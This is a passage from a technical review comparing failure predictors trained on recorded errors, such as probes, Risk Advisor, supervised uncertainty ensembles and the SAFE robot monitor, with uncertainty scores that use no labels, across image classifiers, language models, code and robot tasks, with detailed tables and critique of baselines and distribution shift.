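H(p) is the entropy of p in bits. Lahoti and colleagues add it to account for noisy data and unfamiliar inputs. However, the score depends only on p. It rises with p until p reaches 2/3, so adding the entropy doesn't change the ranking of cases below that point. Above it the score falls, and a case that is certain to be an error scores 1.00, the same as one with a 23 percent chance of error. The results therefore mostly measure what the trees learned from recorded errors. Splitting the entropy into noise and disagreement among the ten models may still help explain why a case is risky.

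Five of the nine datasets had training and test data from the same source. The census task is to predict a person's income group, and the law school task is to predict whether a candidate will pass the bar exam. The table gives AUROC for a selection of classifiers:

| Dataset | Classifier | Own confidence | Trust Score | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
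| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Neural network | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Census | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Census | Random forest | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Law school | Neural network | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Law school | Random forest | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Law school | Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

For neural networks, Risk Advisor improved on the classifier's own confidence by at most 0.02. The gains for random forests were 0.12 and 0.15, but the baseline was a specialised uncertainty score for forests, which may have been weak. On the law school data, Trust Score came within 0.03 of Risk Advisor without using any recorded errors. Gollakota and colleagues found that a trained loss predictor added almost nothing to a random forest's own probabilities on their datasets.

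The law school result for logistic regression is harder to attribute to a weak baseline, because both alternatives did badly. A simple classifier can make systematic errors that a more flexible model can learn to predict. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which one class forms a ring around the other. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, and Risk Advisor identified the regions that the classifier got wrong. Replacing the classifier with a more flexible one would remove many of those errors.

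The other four datasets had a deliberate shift between training and test data. For example, the heart disease classifiers were trained on patients from the United States and tested on patients from the United States and other countries. Risk Advisor beat the classifier's own confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and classifier. The exception was a random forest on the heart data, where Risk Advisor had an AUROC of 0.72 and the classifier's confidence had 0.75. The census, law school and heart test sets included the group used for training, which makes the shift milder.

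### Graded answers from language models

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained failure predictors for six small language models, versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They trained the predictors on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks.

They compared three kinds of predictor. The first was a probe on the model's last hidden state. The second combined a probe with LoRA, which trains a small number of weights added to a copy of the language model, so that the hidden state could adapt to the task. For the third, they also used LoRA, but asked the adapted copy whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

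Kapoor and colleagues also penalised the adapted copy for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities. The penalty raised average AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716 but cut calibration error from 29.9 to 10.8 percent. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

The test was MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended version without answer options. The baselines were token probabilities, agreement among ten sampled answers, and two ways of asking the model for its confidence. LoRA with the question in words performed best overall. The probe beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones.

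About 1,000 graded answers were enough for the best predictor to beat the simpler baselines on open-ended questions. They were almost as useful as 20,000, and additional answers helped less after about 5,000. The MMLU test was somewhat harder than a random split of one dataset because MMLU was not among the 16 training benchmarks. In Stacey and colleagues' scheme, this corresponds to training on a mixture that excludes the test dataset.

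The comparison with sampling may favor the trained predictors. Kapoor and colleagues lacked the resources to search for good sampling settings, so they chose them arbitrarily. Agreement among the samples was fairly well calibrated but poor at ranking answers. In later tests on larger models, agreement was often one of the best single scores.

The labels were also imperfect. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human estimates by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 points for GPT-4.

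### What the predictor learns from the answers

A predictor might succeed by learning which topics the model often gets wrong, without judging the answer. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and correctness labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones. A predictor trained on these records could learn only how the questions related to errors. It did about as well as the probe and much worse than the predictor trained on the real answers. A question's topic therefore helps considerably in predicting errors, but the best predictor also learned to judge answers.

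Much of this knowledge is not specific to one model. A predictor based on Mistral 7B ranked the answers of LLaMA-2 7B better than one based on LLaMA-2 7B did. General-purpose text representations, computed without access to the answering model, did about as well as the probe on the answering model's hidden state. Xiao, Patil and colleagues later supported this conclusion by using records from eight models to predict the errors of a ninth.

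Kapoor and colleagues also applied the predictor to 62 easy programming problems, although its training data contained no programming. For Mistral 7B, the trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.662 when the model judged its own answers. For LLaMA-2 7B, the figures were 0.800 and 0.569, but that model solved only two of the problems, so this result is almost meaningless. Calibration improved for Mistral 7B and became slightly worse for the other two models tested.

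A user study with 181 participants tested whether people use such scores. Each participant answered 60 MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct, and some versions of the study showed a confidence score with the model's answer. About 20 people took part in each version. When the scores came from the trained predictor, people accepted answers with high scores more often and answers with low scores less often. They largely ignored randomly generated scores.

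The confidence scores influenced when people relied on the model but had little effect on average accuracy. The weakest participants benefited most. Participants learned after every question whether the answer was right, so they could work out how reliable the model was without the scores. Most users of a language model don't get that feedback, so the scores might matter more to them.

### Learning to combine uncertainty scores

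A more direct way to measure the value of failure records is to give the predictor only uncertainty scores and compare it with the best single score. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) made this comparison in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all well behind current models. The scores came from token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, and the models' judgements of their own answers.

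The researchers turned each answer into a list of scores with a label. They then trained four kinds of model to combine the scores: a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They call the result a supervised ensemble, although it combines scores rather than copies of the language model.

The nine datasets covered mathematics (OpenR1-Math and BigMath), factual questions (HotpotQA and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (DROP), two sets of programming problems, and paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. For the paragraphs, the predictor made a separate prediction for each factual claim. The researchers pooled the two programming sets, which gave eight tests for each of the four models, or 32 settings. In each setting they drew 25 random splits, with 70 percent of the data available for training and 30 percent for testing.

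The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. It also had the highest PRR in 30 of 32. The size of the gain varied a good deal:

| Type of output | Typical AUROC of the best single score | Gain from the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.65 to 0.86 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| Code | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Claims in paragraphs | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

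Average AUROC over the 20 settings with short answers rose from 0.788 to 0.819. The gains were most consistent on reading comprehension, where AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06 for every model.

In both exceptions, one outcome was rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94 percent of BigMath right, and GPT-4o mini got only 8 percent of SimpleQA right. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also got 94 percent of HotpotQA right and the combination still gained 0.03.

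Chauhan and colleagues report that gains can appear with as few as 100 labelled answers. Logistic regression and the weighted average often reached their best level with 100 to 200, while a random forest needed 300 to 500. They note that Bakman and colleagues had earlier found gains from 100 labels too. However, 100 BigMath answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash contain only about six errors.

### How strong the baselines were

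The researchers picked the best single score in each setting by its results on the test set. This favours the baseline, because an engineer would have to choose a score before seeing those results. The choice matters because the same score can perform differently across models. On OpenR1-Math, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.64 for GPT-4o. Choosing the right score also requires labelled answers, and the same labels could train a combination of scores with little extra work.

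The combinations had a similar advantage, since the headline result uses the best of four in each setting. Logistic regression alone is a fairer comparison. In the published results, rounded to two decimal places, it beat the best single score in 25 settings, tied in five and lost in two. The single score still had the advantage of being chosen with knowledge of the test results, so this is good evidence that the labels helped.

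Some of the gain may come from using many scores at once, which can be done without labels. The baselines include scores that combine two signals by a fixed formula, but no plain average of all the scores, which would have shown how much the learned weights contributed.

The combination also depends on which scores are available. These are average AUROCs over the 20 settings with short answers:

| Available scores | Best single score | Best combination |
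|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Scores that need only text | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 |

Combining several token-probability scores helped little, probably because they carry much the same information. Training helped the scores that need only text almost as much as it helped the full set. But combined, they were only about as good as the best single score from the full set, so training roughly made up for the lack of token probabilities.

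For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only score has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best of all the scores has 0.818. If both numbers came from the same test answers, the second could not be lower, because the full set includes the text-only scores. The discrepancy of 0.01 is as large as some of the reported gains, which suggests caution about small differences.

The published error margins are also too narrow. They reflect only the variation among 25 splits of the same questions, and a new set of questions would add more. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only about 60 errors on BigMath, so by the Hanley and McNeil formula an AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.03. The standard error of the difference between two scores is smaller, because both are computed on the same answers, but a gain of 0.01 in a single setting is still weak evidence, and the consistency across settings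 is stronger.

The combinations did much better on calibration. The best one had a lower calibration error than any single score in 29 of 32 settings, and its error never exceeded 0.06. This comparison is less fair than the one on AUROC because the combinations had learned from labels how often answers were wrong, while the single scores were raw numbers. Platt scaling the single scores with the same labels would probably have removed much of the difference.

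### How closely the records match the test

After a random split, the training and test answers come from the same version of the model and the same set of questions, and they have about the same error rate. The same grader also labels both sets, so a trained predictor can raise its measured AUROC by learning the grader's systematic mistakes, but an uncertainty score can't.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers and the claims in paragraphs, including those it had written itself. Two members of the research team checked 400 short answers without seeing its labels. They agreed with the grader on 98.8 and 96.2 percent, and with each other on 97.5 percent. The grader agreed with people about equally often on its own answers and on GPT-4o's. Large grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the gains on short answers, but this check did not cover the paragraphs. For code, the labels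 came from running tests, so a model grader's biases can't explain the gains of 0.01 to 0.02.

Chauhan and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on a different but related one, using pairs such as OpenR1-Math and BigMath. They tested each pair in both directions, except for code, where they tested only one. Of the 28 settings in total, the best transferred combination beat the best single score in 23, tied in two and lost in three. It lost by 0.01 on BigMath for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.01 on SimpleQA for GPT-4o mini and 0.02 on code for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

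The transferred combination's AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combination trained on the test dataset's own records, and in 13 settings it was no lower. Weights for uncertainty scores may transfer more easily than rules about particular topics, because disagreement among samples can suggest an error in almost any mathematics problem.

The type of task and the language model stayed the same in every transfer. For example, the prompts about rivers and mushrooms both asked for a paragraph of facts, and the grader checked the claims in both against Wikipedia. Chauhan and colleagues did not test whether a combination trained on mathematics works on factual questions, or whether one trained on GPT-4o's answers works on Gemini's. They expect that the losses could be much larger in those cases.

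## Tests on data that differ from the records

The combinations of uncertainty scores that Chauhan and colleagues trained beat the best single score in 23 of 28 transfers between related datasets. Probes can lose more accuracy on new data, because the hidden states they read also encode the topic and format of an answer, and a pattern that accompanies errors in one dataset may be unrelated to errors in another. To measure this loss, Stacey and colleagues built an evaluation called ProbeDrift and trained over 2,000 probes, mainly for two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main comparison, each probe was trained on 1,800 graded answers, so only the kind of data varied.

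### Short answers

Three of the six test datasets, SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, have answers about two words long. The grader was AlignScore, a small model that estimates how well a response agrees with the reference answer. The table gives the average PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. Both probes are small neural networks, one using the middle layer and the other using the last layer.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | HUQ-SATMD (hybrid) | Sequence probability |
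|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every row. The middle-layer probe scores 0.06 higher than sequence probability on matching data and 0.11 to 0.31 lower everywhere else. On Gemma, the probe scores lower even on matching data, at 0.58 against 0.64.

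Only one trained method, HUQ-SATMD, beat sequence probability in any of the shifted settings. This hybrid combines sequence probability with a probe based on Mahalanobis distances. In the leave-one-out setting on Llama, it scored 0.59, a lead of 0.02. Grading the same answers by exact match reversed the order, with the hybrid at 0.66 and sequence probability at 0.69. The hybrid also trailed on Gemma, at 0.59 against 0.64.

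The rows run from what Stacey and colleagues regard as the mildest shift to the most severe, but the middle-layer probe did worst in the third row. There it was trained on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and its PRR on CoQA fell to 0.03, compared with 0.33 when it was trained on summaries. MedQUAD and CoQA are both question-answering datasets, but such datasets can have little in common. The researchers acknowledge that their settings mix changes in topic, answer length, difficulty and variety.

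The main results use one random seed per probe, which probably slightly overstates the middle-layer probe's performance. On a smaller group of three datasets, its leave-one-out PRR was 0.36 with that seed and 0.31 averaged over five seeds. When the probe was trained on a different task, the figures were 0.30 and 0.22.

### Long answers and the choice of grader

The other three test datasets have answers of 21 to 54 words on average. PubMedQA contains biomedical questions, and XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news articles to summarise. Sequence probability does no better than chance on them, with an average PRR of −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. The middle-layer probe, which is trained on recorded failures, reaches 0.32 on both models when its training data match the test data. Under shift, its PRR falls to between 0.03 and 0.12 on Llama and between −0.05 and 0.10 on Gemma. Scores based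 on sampling several answers average at most 0.10. In these tests, neither training on recorded failures nor estimating uncertainty predicted errors in long answers well enough to be useful when the data differed from the records.

That result depends heavily on the grader. Stacey and colleagues also trained probes on grades from OpenAI's GPT-5, which they asked to score each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the middle-layer probe's PRR on PubMedQA for Llama:

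| Grader in training | Grader in testing | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 grades both the training and test answers, the probe keeps two-thirds of its score when it is trained on a different task. But the same probe is no better than guessing when AlignScore grades the test answers, even if the training and test data match. The two graders evidently rate long answers differently. One reason may be that Llama sometimes answers a PubMedQA question with only a yes or no, and AlignScore scores those answers low.

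GPT-5 may be the better grader. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of XSum summaries without seeing the grades. GPT-5's grades agreed with the researcher's preferences more often than they disagreed, by 52 percentage points, compared with 32 points for AlignScore. With so few pairs, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the check did not include PubMedQA. The probe may also have gained by learning patterns specific to GPT-5's grading. The choice of grader matters much less for short answers, where training on GPT-5's grades changed the leave-one-out PRR, as measured by AlignScore, only from 0.52 to 0.56.

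### A direction that moves

A probe could fail on new data because the hidden states no longer contain any sign of correctness, or because they contain it in a different place. Stacey and colleagues favour the second explanation. Probes trained on each test dataset's own records work, so the information must be present.

In one illustration, Llama's middle-layer hidden states were compressed to two dimensions, chosen to predict the grade on the training records. When those records came from TriviaQA, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the grades of new TriviaQA answers. When they came from other datasets, the correlation was only 0.26 or 0.27. For new PubMedQA answers, it fell from 0.35 with training on PubMedQA to slightly below zero with training on other datasets. In every case, the predictions still fitted the data they were trained on.

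A simple model shows how a moved direction hurts a linear probe, which scores a hidden state by its position along one line. Suppose right and wrong answers form two equally round clouds of points whose centres are d standard deviations apart. If the probe's line makes an angle θ with the line between the centres, then

AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 1.5, the AUROC is 0.86 when the lines coincide, 0.70 at 60 degrees and 0.50 at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees it is below 0.50, which is how a probe can do worse than guessing.

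In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for Qwen 2.5 7B on seven datasets and measured these angles for each pair. For TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of general-knowledge questions, cos θ was above 0.7, and probes trained on one worked on the other. For most pairs, including those that paired general knowledge with biology or arithmetic, cos θ was below 0.5 and transfer was poor.

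"Orthogonal" is an overstatement. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of these hidden states would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The correlation between the cosine and the loss in AUROC was 0.59, so the angle accounts for only about a third of the variation. Real hidden states also vary more in some directions than in others, and two probes can have quite different weights but make similar predictions.

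Their other experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained a probe on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh, and performance still dropped substantially. They then looked for the best combination of the six separate probes, using labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights. This combination still performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset alone, so the direction required for that dataset was not a combination of the other six.

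Performance can also decline gradually. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false on simple factual recall. The probes also worked on similar recall tasks but did much worse on most tasks that required counting facts. Their performance on arithmetic also dropped quickly once an expression had more than one operation.

### Layers, pooling and more records

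Stacey and colleagues found that two details of a probe matter more under shift than its overall design. One is the layer it reads, and the other is how it pools the hidden states of the answer's tokens into one input. These are average PRRs over six language models on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA:

| Hidden states | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
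| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The three versions differ by at most 0.04 on held-out records from the same source. Engineers usually choose between versions on such records, so they would have little reason to prefer the first. The best layer also varies, and for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, it was eight layers after the middle.

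Most of the alternative networks tried for the probe had about the same PRR under shift, although some ways of fitting a purely linear probe were clearly worse. Adding records from a different task did not make up for the difference in data either. On Llama, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice as many records and rose only to 0.32 with four times as many.

### Returning to the uncertainty score

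If the probe is better on familiar cases and sequence probability on unfamiliar short ones, a system can switch between them. Stacey and colleagues' version, Hybrid Back-Off, first measures each new case's Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training data. It ranks this distance among those of the N training cases, counting from the nearest, and divides the rank by N + 1 to get R. The weight on sequence probability is then

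R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 if R > 0.5

and the probe gets the rest. A case at R = 0.2, which is closer than about 80 percent of the training cases, gets 70 percent sequence probability and 30 percent probe. Any case beyond the median distance gets sequence probability alone. The older HUQ hybrids do the opposite, adding the trained score only for unfamiliar cases, where it is least reliable.

The results for short answers, again in PRR, were:

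| Training data | Llama: sequence probability | Llama: Hybrid Back-Off | Gemma: sequence probability | Gemma: Hybrid Back-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The three larger shifts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On matching data, Hybrid Back-Off beat both the probe and sequence probability, the two methods it blends, even though the probe has little influence. If new cases are as spread out as the training cases, the half beyond the median distance don't use the probe at all, and the probe's average weight is only an eighth. Under the larger shifts, nearly every case is beyond that distance, so Hybrid Back-Off matches sequence probability. The method therefore protects against a bad probe, but it does not make what the probe learned transfer to new data.

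Hybrid Back-Off also depends on having a good score to fall back on. On long answers that score is no better than chance, and Hybrid Back-Off's PRR on matching data was 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. The published version also ranks the probe's scores and the sequence probabilities across the whole test set before blending them. A live system receives cases one at a time, so it would have to rank each one against stored cases.

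### Programs in a new language or from a new benchmark

Computer code is useful for checking these results because its correctness can be tested. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models to write programs and then say whether each one was correct. The uncertainty score was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to "Yes". They compared this with a linear probe on the model's hidden state at the same moment, trained on programs labelled by running tests.

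They changed the data in two ways. One was to switch between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The other was to keep the source of the puzzles but switch between Python, C++ and Java. No problem appeared in both training and testing. The table gives AUROC:

| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3-Coder-30B: confidence | Probe | gpt-oss-20b: confidence | Probe |
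|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → same | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.690 |
| BigCodeBench → same | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
| One language → same | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| One language → another | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.693 |

The probe outperforms confidence in all six tests on data that match the records. When the language changes, its lead falls from 0.119 to a statistically insignificant 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, and from 0.163 to almost zero for gpt-oss. When the benchmark changes, the probe does worse than confidence in three of four cases.

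Much of what transfers is an ability to recognise hard problems. Under a change of language, Campos and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81 when they pooled programs across problems, but only between 0.58 and 0.64 when they compared programs written for the same problem. The predictors can therefore help decide which problems need testing, but they are poor at picking the best of several attempts.

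The study also tried to find a direction that stays the same when the data change. The researchers predicted whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right, rather than whether the program itself was right. They copied parts of the hidden state from one run into another and searched for a six-dimensional part that made the second run adopt the first run's verdict. After a change of language, a probe restricted to that part reached 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. Random parts of the same size did far worse, so small size alone doesn't explain the gain. But the restricted probe was slightly worse than the ordinary one on gpt-oss, and for Qwen3-Coder it fell to 0.485, below chance, when the test moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

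### Why other studies report good transfer

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Their predictor, UHead, is a small network that reads a language model's token probabilities and its attention weights, which measure how much the language model draws on each earlier token. They trained UHead on claims in biographies written by Mistral 7B, then tested it on claims about cities, films, books and four other topics. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.10 to 0.23 higher than that of the best score that needs no labels. A version for Gemma 2 9B, trained on English biographies, also beat the best such score by 0.09 to 0.13 on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German.

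UHead did badly in ProbeDrift, where its PRR on short answers for Llama fell from 0.63 on matching data to 0.17 in the leave-one-out setting. However, Shelmanov and colleagues changed the topic or the language and kept almost everything else the same. Their prompts were always requests for facts about something famous, the predictor always judged single claims, and GPT-4o always supplied the labels. ProbeDrift also changed the form of the questions and answers, and it applied UHead to whole answers, which UHead was not designed to judge. Together, the two results suggest that a new topic harms performance less than a new kind of task does.

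Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested a wider range of shifts. Their probes flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. They trained on about 25,000 responses, in which Claude 4 Sonnet had checked the details by web search. These are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with a linear probe:

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Best token-probability score | Probe |
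|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers, as in training) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, new) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics, new) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The probe's performance did not drop on medical answers. Its lead was smaller in mathematics, which differed more from the training data, and with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored slightly higher there than the probe (0.852 against 0.845). Performance also fell when Obeso and colleagues changed only the form of the training data. On long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, and training on more short answers did not close the gap.

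Stacey and colleagues retested the published probes for Llama-3.1-8B, treating each answer as one item. The average PRR was 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. The retest changed more than the data, so these scores alone don't refute the probes. Two of the three long datasets consist of summaries, where an error is a conflict with the article, whereas the probes learned to detect invented facts about the world. The probes also had a PRR of only 0.37 on TriviaQA, well below sequence probability's 0.69, even though they had trained on that dataset and Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 on it for the stronger version. A difference in topic can't explain this result, so the cause is probably the prompts, the grader or the way of scoring an answer.

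Whether a trained predictor stays ahead on shifted data depends as much on the rival method as on the shift. On long texts the scores that need no labels were weak, so a trained predictor could lose some accuracy and still beat them. The same loss puts it behind on short answers, where sequence probability is strong. The result also depends on the language model. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared a linear probe with the top softmax probability on MMLU, without any large shift. The probe's AUROC was 0.829 against 0.650 for softmax on Qwen3-8B, but 0.811 against 0.809 on Llama-3.1-8B. If a shift lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 on each model and left the softmax scores unchanged, the probe would still be well ahead on Qwen3-8B but behind on Llama-3.1-8B.

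Stacey and colleagues' survey of probe research lists seven papers in which a new probe beat its baselines under distribution shift, including those by Shelmanov et al., Obeso et al. and Kapoor et al. By their count, none of the seven compared the new probe under shift with both a token-probability score and a simple probe on a middle layer.

### Image classifiers under shift

Jaeger and colleagues addressed the same question earlier, in their 2022 benchmark of image classifiers. They tested ConfidNet, the network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, on larger datasets and several kinds of shift. The table gives the percentage of retained answers that were wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

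| Dataset and shift | Matching data: softmax | ConfidNet | Shifted data: softmax | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: wildlife photographs, new cameras | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| BREEDS: everyday objects and animals, new varieties | 0.8 | 0.8 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100: corrupted images | 7.0 | 7.3 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10: corrupted images | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| CAMELYON: tissue samples, new hospital | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

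Unlike the language-model probes, the trained score did not get much worse under shift. On most datasets it performed about as well as softmax both before and after the shift. On iWildCam it was far worse than softmax even on matching data, so the shift was not the cause. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that ConfidNet and two other learned confidence scores had failed to generalize from the simple datasets in their original papers to more complex ones.

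In both columns, the classifier itself makes many more errors under most of these shifts. For example, the average error rate among retained answers is about four times as high on corrupted CIFAR-100 images as on clean images, whichever score is used to reject answers. The choice of score makes a small difference by comparison.

The results on CAMELYON, the medical dataset, favour ConfidNet most clearly. ConfidNet halved the error rate on tissue from familiar hospitals and kept a lead of about one percentage point on tissue from a new one. The smaller lead is uncertain because the results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues ran the experiments on this dataset ten times instead of the usual five. The classifiers in these comparisons were small convolutional networks. The benchmark also included more accurate vision transformers, but Jaeger and colleagues did not test ConfidNet on them.

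## Robot trials

Few robot studies compare predictors trained on recorded failures with methods that use none. *SAFE* and *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) do so directly. An early comparison with ensemble uncertainty, in *FIRE* (2020), had mixed results. Most other studies compare only methods of the same kind. Xu and colleagues, Römer and colleagues, and Seligmann and colleagues test detectors trained only on successes against other detectors that learn from no failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that all learn from failures.

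### How SAFE turns hidden states into an alarm

In each cycle, a VLA reads the camera images and the instruction, plans a short sequence of movements and carries out the first part. Its last layer produces several hidden-state vectors per cycle, which *SAFE* records and reduces to one vector e_t, for example by averaging them.

In the version called SAFE-MLP, a network g with two layers converts each vector into a number, and the logistic function σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. The risk score is the sum of these outputs since the start of the rollout:

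s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

If the output is 0.1 in every cycle of a normal rollout, the score after 20 cycles is 2. If the robot drops a pot after the tenth cycle and the output is 0.9 from then on, the score after 20 cycles is 10.

Because each label covers a whole rollout, training pushes the outputs towards 1 throughout a failed rollout, even for cycles when the robot was still doing well, and towards 0 throughout a successful one. The loss is linear in each output, so for a group of cycles with similar hidden states, the best output is 1 if failed rollouts outweigh successful ones in the group, and 0 otherwise. This makes the score closer to a count of suspicious cycles than to a probability of failure. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses cross-entropy to train a recurrent network, which carries memory from one cycle to the next.

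The sum grows even in a normal rollout, so its threshold has to change over time. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using successful rollouts of the predictor's training tasks. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond per cycle.

### What SAFE was tested on

The researchers tested three published VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in a simulator. Each VLA attempted every task 50 times. Three randomly chosen tasks were "unseen", meaning that the failure predictor had no records of them, although the VLA itself had trained on them. The researchers also tested a reimplementation of π0 on two kinds of robot in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot setups. Each robot had four tasks, one of them unseen, with 100 attempts per task.

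π0-FAST controlled a real robot arm in 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth. Each task had 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts, for a total of 780. Three of the tasks were unseen.

The simulated datasets contain few failures relative to their size. For example, π0 succeeded in 85.2 percent of its LIBERO attempts. The predictor trained on 210 rollouts, 60 percent of those from seven tasks, which at that rate would include about 31 failures.

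Failed LIBERO rollouts always run to the time limit, so their length would reveal the outcome. To prevent this, the researchers scored all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### SAFE against scores that use no failures

Some of the rival scores use the overlap between consecutive plans. For example, a robot might plan to be at 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres in its next four steps, carry out the first two, and then plan again. If the new plan also starts with 3 and 4 centimetres, the plans agree. If it starts with 1 and 0 centimetres, the mean squared difference is (2² + 4²) / 2 = 10, which suggests that the robot is no longer following a consistent plan. STAC, an earlier detector, samples many plans in each cycle and compares their distributions, while STAC-Single compares only one plan per cycle.

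The table gives AUROC on unseen simulated tasks, averaged over three random choices of those tasks:

| Method | Uses failures | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| STAC, ten plans | No | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
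| STAC-Single | No | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gripper variation, ten plans | No | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
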